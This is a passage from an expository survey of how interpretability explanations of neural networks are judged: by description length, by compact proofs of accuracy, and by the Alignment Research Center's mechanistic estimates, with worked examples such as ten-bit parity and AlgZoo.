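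They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than the rest. These results agree with the earlier studies, but the models in each family share an architecture and training data, which could also make their activations similar. The test also used the published circuits to decide which parts could safely change, so it was not independent of them.

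Finally, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts different kinds of tokens with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, and no different for articles and prepositions. Sun and Toneva see this as a first step towards breaking a complex task into simpler ones. The pattern is plausible, but there is no known right answer to check it against, and a score above 0.48 does not show that the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks.

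The method measures similarity with linear formulas, so it may miss an algorithm that two networks share but encode in different nonlinear forms. Sun and Toneva acknowledge this and suggest that a broader notion of representation will need a broader measure of similarity. But a measure that allowed any conversion would have the original problem, because it could match the activations of any two networks that keep all the information about their inputs.

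## Short description as the standard

When several explanations of a network pass the same causal test, one way to choose is to take the shortest. Someone who understands the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, ... can describe its first thousand terms in one sentence instead of copying them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, hold that compression and comprehension are closely linked, and that good explanations compress observations by exploiting their regularities.

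Under the length standard, an explanation is good to the extent that it takes fewer bits to write down than the thing it explains. An explanation that is wrong in places also needs corrections, and these count towards its length:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver exactly what a network does. The sender transmits an explanation, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the network's behaviour. Statisticians call this message a *two-part code*, and the principle of *minimum description length* is to minimise its total length. A very short explanation that is usually wrong doesn't reduce the total, because the corrections are long.

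### Ten-bit parity

Suppose a network takes ten bits and outputs their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. XOR is the two-bit version. There are 1,024 possible inputs, so if the sender and receiver agree on an order for them, a table of the outputs takes 1,024 bits, one per input.

A rule takes far fewer bits. In a programming language with 64 possible characters, each character takes 6 bits. The program `sum(x)%2` counts the bits in `x` that are on and gives the remainder after division by 2. It has eight characters, so it takes 48 bits.

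Now suppose the trained network gets three inputs wrong. The rule is then a slightly inaccurate explanation of this network, so the sender also has to name the exceptions. Naming one input out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so naming three takes roughly 30, plus a few bits to say how many there are. The receiver flips the rule's output on those inputs and recovers the network's exact behaviour from a message of about 80 bits in total.

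| Exceptions | Rule | Naming the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 bits | 0 bits | 48 bits |
| 3 | 48 bits | 30 bits | 78 bits |
| 50 | 48 bits | 500 bits | 548 bits |
| 98 | 48 bits | 980 bits | 1,028 bits |

With 98 exceptions, the message is longer than the table, even though the rule is still right on 90% of inputs. A more efficient code for the list allows more exceptions before this happens, since 100 exceptions then need only about 470 bits. But if the rule is wrong on half the inputs, even an efficiently coded list takes about 1,019 bits, and using the rule saves no space.

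The complete lookup table passed the prediction standard but fails this one because it saves no bits. An exact copy of the network saves only a few. Extending the XOR network to ten inputs with ten hidden units requires 120 weights and biases, which take 960 bits at 8 bits each.

A short rule for a network's outputs doesn't describe how the network produces them. For example, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for a single task, and the same one-sentence description of the task fits all six. To learn about the inside of a network, we have to describe its activations or its weights.

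### Describing the activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, which learn dictionaries of features. Researchers usually train these autoencoders to keep few features active, assuming that fewer features are easier to interpret. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead proposed choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description among those whose reconstruction error is below a fixed limit.

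Suppose the dictionary has D features, of which k are active on a given token. The sender has to say which features are active and how strongly, with B bits for each strength. This takes at most about

k × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where log₂ D is the number of bits needed to pick one entry from the dictionary. The receiver also needs the dictionary itself, but the sender transmits it only once, so its cost per token becomes small as the amount of text grows.

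One autoencoder trained on GPT-2 has a dictionary of 25,000 features (D), of which an average of 65 are active per token (k). With 7 bits for each feature's strength, the description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 activations directly. The sparsest possible dictionary would have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature was active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this description would take 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405, and the size of the dictionary would rule the scheme out anyway. They acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the ordinary autoencoder, which loses about 7% of the variation in the activations while the alternatives lose none.

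Counting bits can also give a different answer from counting active features. Suppose that features A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently. Encoding them takes 0.94 bits per token on average. An autoencoder could instead learn three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. Fewer features are then active on average (0.19 instead of 0.20), so a method that rewards sparsity favours the three features, but the description grows to 0.95 bits. The three features do save bits if A and B usually occur together, taking only 0.60 bits if both are present 9% of the time and each is alone 1% of the time. Ayonrinde and colleagues hoped that minimising description length would reduce *feature splitting*, in which larger dictionaries replace one useful feature with many narrow ones, such as dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

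The researchers tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same error. When many features were active at once, the features looked like dots or small fragments. When very few were active, they looked like whole digits from the data. The autoencoder with the shortest description had an intermediate number of active features, which looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

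Ayonrinde and colleagues required a description to be short and also to satisfy *independent additivity*, which means that a person can understand each feature separately and combine the results to understand several together. An autoencoder that adds up one direction per active feature meets this second requirement. One that combines its features in a more complicated way might give a shorter description, but each feature's meaning could then depend on all the others.

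### Describing the weights

Activations are only the results of a network's calculations, so Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tried to find a short description of the weights instead. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, splits the weights into components with three properties:

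- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any given input.
- Each component is as simple as possible, for instance because it involves few layers.

A component is a full set of weights, most of which may be zero, so it can include parts of many units. Requiring the components to add up to the original weights is stricter than requiring the same outputs, because different weights can produce the same outputs.

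In one experiment, a network with 50 hidden units had learned to approximate 100 functions, one for each input. Each function added the input to max(0, input). Because there were fewer units than functions, a list of what each unit did would have mixed the functions together. The method found 100 components that each mainly computed one function. Braun and colleagues then switched off half the components at random. The output changed little when the components for the active inputs stayed on, and much more when they were among those switched off. Some components still computed part of a second function.

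The method needed a lot of memory, because each component took up as much as the whole network. It also worked only if the researchers chose roughly the right number of components per input. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made it more practical by using smaller pieces, each a grid of weights formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. They also trained small networks to predict which pieces matter on a given input. The other pieces should be unnecessary, so the method reduces them by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. The new method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including two that were too difficult for the earlier method.

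In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They switched off supposedly unnecessary pieces at random, and also searched for the combinations that would do the most damage when switched off. They ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed about 205 at each position in a text.

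The description is short, but it leaves out a lot. The original model's loss, the usual measure of a language model's errors in predicting text, was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces switched on and 2.94 with only those the method marked as necessary. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also show how a decomposition can turn into a lookup table. For each text in the training data, we could invent a component that gives the right output on that text and mark it as the only one needed there. One more component could make all the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every output in the training data and uses only one component at a time. But we could construct it without looking inside the network, and it doesn't explain how the network works.

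Their method excludes this case by requiring the output to stay the same whichever of the unnecessary components are on, because the components invented for other texts would interfere with the output. The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas two methods based on activations used almost all of the extra capacity.

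This protection is incomplete. The divergence between the new and original outputs, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that nobody should require complete robustness, because a search can combine many tiny side effects that never matter in practice. They think better robustness is achievable but do not know how much is necessary.

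There may also be many ways to split the same weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe parameter decompositions as "otherwise nonunique" and narrow the choice by tying each piece to the features it reads from or writes to the activations. They demonstrate this on Qwen-3-8B, a much larger language model.

A deeper problem is deciding what should be short. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the network's computation, and say that a short description of the weights it uses is only a proxy. They know of no general measure of how simple a computation is. Others have chosen different targets. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) mentions a method that reconstructs gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in the weights. Researchers who prove properties of networks measure the length of the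 proof.

### Setting a minimum for faithfulness

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use the two parts of the code to measure two qualities of an explanation. The length of the explanation is its complexity, and the length of the corrections measures its faithfulness. They propose that a person decide how faithful the explanation has to be, then look for the least complex one that is faithful enough, rather than minimise the sum of the two lengths.

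Their reason is that a network differs from the data statisticians usually describe. Measurements contain noise, and a rule that fits every measurement exactly also fits the noise. Minimising the combined length of the rule and its corrections helps prevent this, because a more complicated rule has to shorten the corrections by more than it lengthens the rule. But a network's weights are fully known, and its calculations contain no measurement noise. If the parity network gives a strange answer on three inputs, that answer is part of what the network does, and we only have to decide whether we need to know about it.

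Suppose a cruder rule for the parity network takes 20 bits but is wrong on seven inputs. Correcting those errors brings its total to about 90 bits, compared with 78 for `sum(x)%2`, so we would not choose it if we were minimising the total. But someone who can tolerate errors on 1% of inputs could use the cruder rule without corrections as a shorter explanation. If no errors are allowed, minimising the total and choosing the shortest explanation give the same result, because the list of exceptions becomes part of the explanation.

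Gauderis and colleagues also require each part of an explanation to be faithful. They treat a network as a diagram of boxes and wires, in which each box performs a calculation. A description of a box must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct that calculation, within the tolerated error. This rules out descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every box. They call an explanation *compositional* if we can work out what the whole network does from what the parts do and how they fit together. If every part is exactly right, so is the whole, but later parts can amplify small errors in earlier ones, so it is safer to check the whole as well.

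The length of a compositional explanation is at most the sum of two parts. *Representation complexity* is the number of bits needed to describe the boxes and the wiring. *Interpretation complexity* is the length needed to relate the boxes to concepts the reader understands, and it varies from reader to reader.

Gauderis and colleagues calculate the representation complexity of a small classifier that takes 64 input features and gives scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire.

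| Version of the classifier | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box connects every input to every score | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| Animals and colours have separate final boxes, but share an earlier one | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| The colour box no longer reads from the shared one | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

The shortest version is also the easiest to study, because a person can examine the colours without thinking about the animals. Gauderis and colleagues designed the example to illustrate this, so it is not evidence that trained networks separate so neatly.

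### Length depends on the code

The number of bits assigned to each part can change which version is shorter, although Gauderis and colleagues say the particular numbers matter less than which version is shorter. If each box or wire takes 80 bits instead of 16, the three totals become 2,288, 2,464 and 2,320 bits, and the single box is the shortest. The third version is still shorter than the second, as it is whatever numbers are used, because it has fewer weights and fewer wires.

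The length of the parity rule depends even more on the choice of language. A language with a single character for parity could express the rule in 6 bits. A language that allows only lists of complete inputs, joined by "or", would have to list all 512 inputs with an odd number of bits on, at 10 bits each, or 5,120 bits in total. The same rule is far shorter than the table in the first language and five times as long as the table in the second. Someone could also invent a language in which one symbol means "whatever this network does". To prevent this, we have to choose the language before examining the network, or count the symbol's definition as part of the explanation.

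Mathematicians partly solve this problem with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object in a fixed general-purpose programming language. Changing the language changes this length by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That difference hardly matters for very long data. But a translator of a few thousand bits is much longer than a 48-bit rule, so this result doesn't settle comparisons between short explanations.

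Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general. If a program could compute it, we could use that program to write another short one that finds and prints the first string whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. But the new program would itself be a description of that string, much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can show that something has a short description by producing one, but we usually can't show that no shorter one exists.

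In practice, researchers only need to compare the explanations they have, using an agreed code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation's length relative to a background theory, which makes it explicit that the length depends on what is assumed. They warn that other measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. For example, counting the things an explanation refers to treats a very complex thing and a very simple one as equal.

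### Short and readable

Gauderis and colleagues accept that a concise description is not necessarily easy to interpret. If we compressed a network's weights like a computer file, the description would be shorter and perfectly faithful, but we would understand the network no better. Independent additivity and compositional faithfulness both help, because they require parts that a person can study separately, but neither guarantees that the parts will mean anything to that person.

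Their further reply is to build the code from concepts that the audience already has, so that representations this audience finds easier to interpret get shorter descriptions. If the code ranks representations as the audience does, one with a shorter description is never harder to interpret, and Gauderis and colleagues prove that compressing the network then always improves the explanation as they measure it. A mathematician's code might have a short word for parity, while a child's might need to describe counting and odd numbers. The same rule would then have a different length in each code, which is reasonable because whether a network is interpretable depends on the audience.

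The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumption. Nobody has a code that reliably matches what people find easy to understand. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical representations, but whether these are easier for a particular audience has to be tested on people, for example by asking them to predict the network's outputs. The length standard therefore can't fully replace the prediction standard.

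Some evidence suggests that short descriptions tend to be readable. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several passages where one piece of their decomposition mattered and one where it didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Once they ignored pieces of very low importance, the results were competitive with those for features from standard activation-based methods. This suggests that the pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text. However, the judge was a language model, and recognising when a piece matters is easier than understanding what it does.

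### Networks with no short description

Most possible functions cannot be compressed much. There are 2^1024 functions from ten bits to one, but fewer than 2^1000 descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits. So in any code, fewer than one function in 16 million has an exact description at least 25 bits shorter than its 1,024-bit truth table.

Trained networks learn from data that contain regularities, so they are not random functions. Gauderis and colleagues cite a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They also cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into parts that each have only a few inputs. The number of parts does not grow exponentially, but there could still be billions of them, and the theorem doesn't imply that any would correspond to a human concept.

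If the conjecture is false for some network, attempts to compress it into concepts that people understand will fail. Gauderis and colleagues regard such a failure as useful information, since their formal results do not depend on the conjecture. However, an attempt may also fail just because the researchers searched badly.

Some of what a network learns may be irregular. For example, a language model that can name the capital of every country has learned a list, and no rule derives "Canberra" from "Australia". An exact description must include every entry, but an explanation of how the model stores and looks up capitals could be short, just as someone can understand how a phone book works without memorising the numbers.

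## Proofs and calculated estimates as the standard

If we know how a network arrives at its outputs, we may be able to establish how often it is right without running it on every input. Under the fourth standard, an explanation is good to the extent that it lets us do this with little computation.

Suppose a network takes ten bits and should output yes only if all ten are on. It multiplies each bit by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts 9, and outputs yes if the total is above 0.5. After training, every weight is within 0.03 of 1, so the network roughly counts the bits that are on. With all ten on, the total is at least 0.7. With nine or fewer on, it is at most 0.27. Checking the ten weights therefore proves that the network is right on all 1,024 inputs.

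An exact copy of the network fails this standard because it saves no computation. A smaller imitation takes little compute to run, but we can't use it to prove anything about the original until we show that the two agree. Without some understanding of both, we would have to run them on every input to show this.

### Proving how often a network is right

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no feed-forward layers. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

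Each proof shows that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. It consists of a program that calculates b from the weights, a general argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, and a record of running the program on one network. The record is by far the longest part, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The general argument holds for any weights, so the bound is true even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be too low to be useful.

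The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. Given 12, 31, 7 and 30, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 31 and most of the rest on 30, so 31 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers has little effect.

The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer when the remaining attention goes to 5s, and also when it goes to 20s, it gives the right answer for any mixture of the two. The proof can therefore cover the input 5, 20, 50, 30 by checking simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 5, 5, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of its fourth power.

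The "sub-cubic" proofs also use the fact that larger numbers get more attention. They group all the numbers well below the largest and treat the whole group as if it were as harmful as its worst member. Gross and colleagues tried 100 versions.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
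| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified account of attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

These are averages over the 151 networks, and the operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two. Shorter proofs generally give weaker guarantees.

The averaging trick in the last row tightens the bound we get by assuming the worst about two quantities separately. Suppose one quantity is y, which runs from 0 to 63, and the other is always between −y and 1 − y. Their sum is never below 0, but adding their separate minimums gives a bound of −63, which would require y to be 0 and 63 at once. The trick adds the second quantity's average, 0.5 − y, to the first and subtracts it from the second. The first is then always 0.5 and the second is at least −0.5, so the bound on the sum is 0.

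*Unexplained dimensionality* is the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. With no structure, we need 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values. The cubic proof divides the network into five tables with 12,800 entries in total, covering things like how much attention the network gives one number when processing another.

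Proofs that used more understanding of the network tended to be shorter. The relation isn't strict, since the proof with the fewest unexplained dimensions in the table takes slightly more operations than the plain sub-cubic one. The evidence also comes from proofs that one team designed for one simple task.

A more direct test compares networks under the same type of proof. Some proofs replace the attention table with a simpler one in which only the size of the attended number matters. Networks whose own tables were closer to this simple pattern tended to have tighter bounds. A bound can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is. A proof in effect sets the unexplained parts of the network to the values that would do the most damage, rather than ablating them with averages or zeros.

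The computation saved grows with the size of the problem. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%. But Gross and colleagues say that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks, and they could not find a computationally efficient way to handle the part of the network that copies numbers to the output.

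### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle they found is that small unexplained errors accumulate. In the network with ten bits, suppose we know only that each weight is within 0.06 of 1. With all ten bits on, the total could be as low as 0.4, so the proof fails. But the total is that low only if every weight is too low by the full 0.06. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over the allowed range, they mostly cancel, and the total typically differs from 1 by only about 0.11.

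Here we could add up the ten actual weights. In a transformer, the equivalent would be multiplying large tables of weights together, which is the work the proof is meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up.

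Later researchers have had the same difficulty. The group-operation networks, where a better explanation gave a stronger guarantee, were still small enough to study by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. The error grows from layer to layer as follows:

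error after a layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.03 after two layers and about 10 after ten.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same unit. In standard crosscoders trained on a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at a unit, on average. Penalising the other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The method gives useful bounds for a single block of units, but its bounds for the whole model still guarantee nothing.

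### Estimating without proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It has since stopped requiring proofs, because a proof must allow for every way errors might line up, even when there is no reason to think they do. ARC instead asks for a *mechanistic estimate*, a number deduced from the network's structure by presuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

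*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by an ARC researcher, illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation by estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. With no reason to expect either parity, we estimate one half. If we then check 100 numbers and find that 60 have an even number of prime factors, someone who relies on sampling would estimate 60%. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 numbers as known and leaves the rest at one half, so its estimate rises by only 10/2^30. If the true share were 60%, there would have to be a reason, and the estimator would need to be given that reason before estimating 60%.

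ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of the network, so a correlation between two units has to be derived from the weights.

The standard is this strict because some failures are too rare to appear in a sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10^−18, so detecting it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately with about a million runs, then multiply the three estimates.

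### Two ways to score an estimate

ARC's stricter measure is *surprise accounting*. An event that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a coin flip carries one bit. The total is

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Before we look inside the network with ten input bits, we might treat each of its 1,024 answers as a coin flip. Finding them all correct would then carry 1,024 bits of surprise. Suppose each weight could equally well have been anything from −2 to 2. The chance that it falls within 0.03 of 1 is 1.5%, which is about 6 bits of surprise, or 61 bits for all ten weights. Once we know that all ten weights are this close to 1, perfect accuracy is certain and adds no surprise, so the explanation reduces the total from 1,024 bits to 61.

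A two-part code has to reproduce everything the network does, but this sum only has to make one fact about the network, such as its accuracy, unsurprising. ARC considers a network fully understood when the sum is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. If the sum is larger, the explanation still attributes to luck something that training must have produced.

The other measure compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many inputs. A mechanistic method passes if it is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC generally considers this easier to achieve than full understanding and more relevant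 in practice.

*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that when an event is rare, a guess of zero is already very accurate in absolute terms. For a probability of one in a million, guessing zero gives a squared error of 10^−12, while sampling 10,000 inputs gives an average of about 10^−10. A method may therefore beat sampling without having found anything about the event, so it should also beat the guess of zero.

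### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks for testing such methods. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that process a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest one it describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller. ARC also built an ideal version by hand. It has two hidden units, u and v, which start at 0 and change with each new number x:

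new u = max(0, x − u + v)

new v = max(0, u − v − x)

After the network has read both numbers, the score for the first position is u − v and the score for the second is v − u. With the inputs 3 and 5, the units go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, the final u − v equals the second number minus the first, so this network is always right.

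The trained network is a slightly distorted copy. The difference between its scores is a weighted difference of the two inputs, with weights that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct weight is larger. In the other two, the weights would have to be equal, but they match only to within about one part in 2^11. ARC uses this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Reaching that precision by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

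| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which weight is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the weights match to one part in 2^11 in two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding, because training probably had to make the weights match. But nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation training involved, so the comparison with 40 bits is a matter of judgement.

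The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking its many regions one by one would have added too much surprise, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. The resulting estimates roughly matched those from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

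ARC does not understand the network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Of its 16 hidden units, one roughly stores the largest number before the latest input, and another roughly stores how much that input raised the maximum. After the inputs 3, 1 and 5, they hold about 3 and 2, which add up to the new maximum. Three other units each track a maximum minus the latest input. Two of them leave one recent input out of the maximum, and the third uses every input so far. Leaving out an input is useful because if it is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest number. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

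But most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to the hand-built design. ARC also has not explained how the approximation errors affect accuracy. It has challenged others to use the network's weights to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. Readers have since described more of the network, largely by observing its activations, but as of October 2026 no estimate seems to have met the challenge.

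### Whether estimates can always match sampling

ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists. According to its *matching sampling principle*, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that is on average at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, provided it is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be at most about as long as the network's list of parameters.

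An early version would have allowed an explanation that only stated the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly drawn questions. A stronger version also requires that someone can find the explanation using no more computation than training took.

The argument for the principle is that a network's average output differs from a simple estimate either for a reason or by chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when the simple estimate is 50%. The reason might be that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation can include. The difference could also be chance, if only ten of the inputs matter and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. In that case the explanation only needs to list the ten inputs, because the estimator can check every combination. This argument is an intuition,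 not a proof, and the principle has bold implications, such as that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

The best evidence so far concerns random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights when its inputs follow a normal distribution. They calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network.

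For example, suppose a unit computes max(0, z), where z is the sum of two independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z has variance 2, and the unit's average output is √2/√(2π), or about 0.564. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.08. In deeper layers, the activations no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so the method also tracks *cumulants*, a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances and continues with measures of departure from a normal distribution. Tracking more of them takes longer but usually gives a better estimate.

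Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, their best method reaches a given high precision about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and guarantees the advantage only for sufficiently wide networks. In tests on networks of width 256 with the usual activation function, max(0, z), the method needed roughly 1,000 times less arithmetic than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when there were four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the current code often runs slower than sampling even where it does less arithmetic.

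The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 600,000 with a relative error below 30%. Guessing zero gives a relative error of 100%, and sampling has an even larger error at such low probabilities.

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on these methods. The task uses random networks with 32 layers, according to Team Puffi, one of the entrants. The team's entry calculates the activations analytically up to the ninth layer, compares them with a sample, and uses the difference to correct a sampled estimate of the final layer. This is a sensible engineering solution, but it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense because it relies on sampled behaviour.

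Trained networks are harder because training can make the statistics that the method leaves out important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer, but it had not fully solved even that case. The 2026 post says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

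A finished network might resist all such analysis. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method of reading it reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could recover the explanation from them. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record structure as it forms.

### What an accurate estimate leaves unexplained

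An accurate estimate of a network's average loss may not explain any particular output. For example, one could correctly calculate that the model giving asthma patients a low risk of dying from pneumonia was highly accurate on past records, without learning that the low scores reflected better treatment. Requiring answers to many questions helps only if one of the questions is about the right group of patients.

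ARC had hoped to go further with *mechanistic anomaly detection*. If we know why a network usually does well, we might notice when it does well on a particular input for a different reason. But according to the 2026 post, nobody has stated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on average loss, so the objection still stands for now.

A second difficulty is that the explanation doesn't have to be understandable to people. ARC expects that it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm will process it. A summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Yet ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". That seems right,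 since a network is interpretable only if some audience can understand the explanation. ARC replies that people can make a network safer without understanding it. They need a reliable estimate of how often it will fail badly, and can then train the network to lower that estimate.

These methods are also very far from working on large models. ARC can't yet estimate the accuracy of a network with 432 parameters as well as sampling can, and language models have billions of parameters and inputs that don't follow a simple distribution. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because, it argues, training optimises the network to look good to us, but nobody has optimised the world that way. It has only recently begun to turn this idea into precise problems.

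ARC argues that the work is worth continuing because trained networks have more structure than random ones, so a method that never does worse than sampling should do much better than sampling on trained networks. If finding the explanation took as long as training, the total cost would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet".

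## The explanation as a map of the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that its explanations may be as large as the networks they explain. An explanation that large is like a map the size of the country it shows, an idea writers have long joked about. In Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), a traveller describes a country whose map-makers kept increasing the scale until they had a map of a mile to the mile. The farmers objected that it would cover the fields and shut out the sun, so the people now use the country as its own map. In Jorge Luis Borges's one-paragraph story *On Exactitude in Science* (1946), an empire's cartographers make a map that matches the empire point for point. Later generations find it useless and abandon it to the weather.

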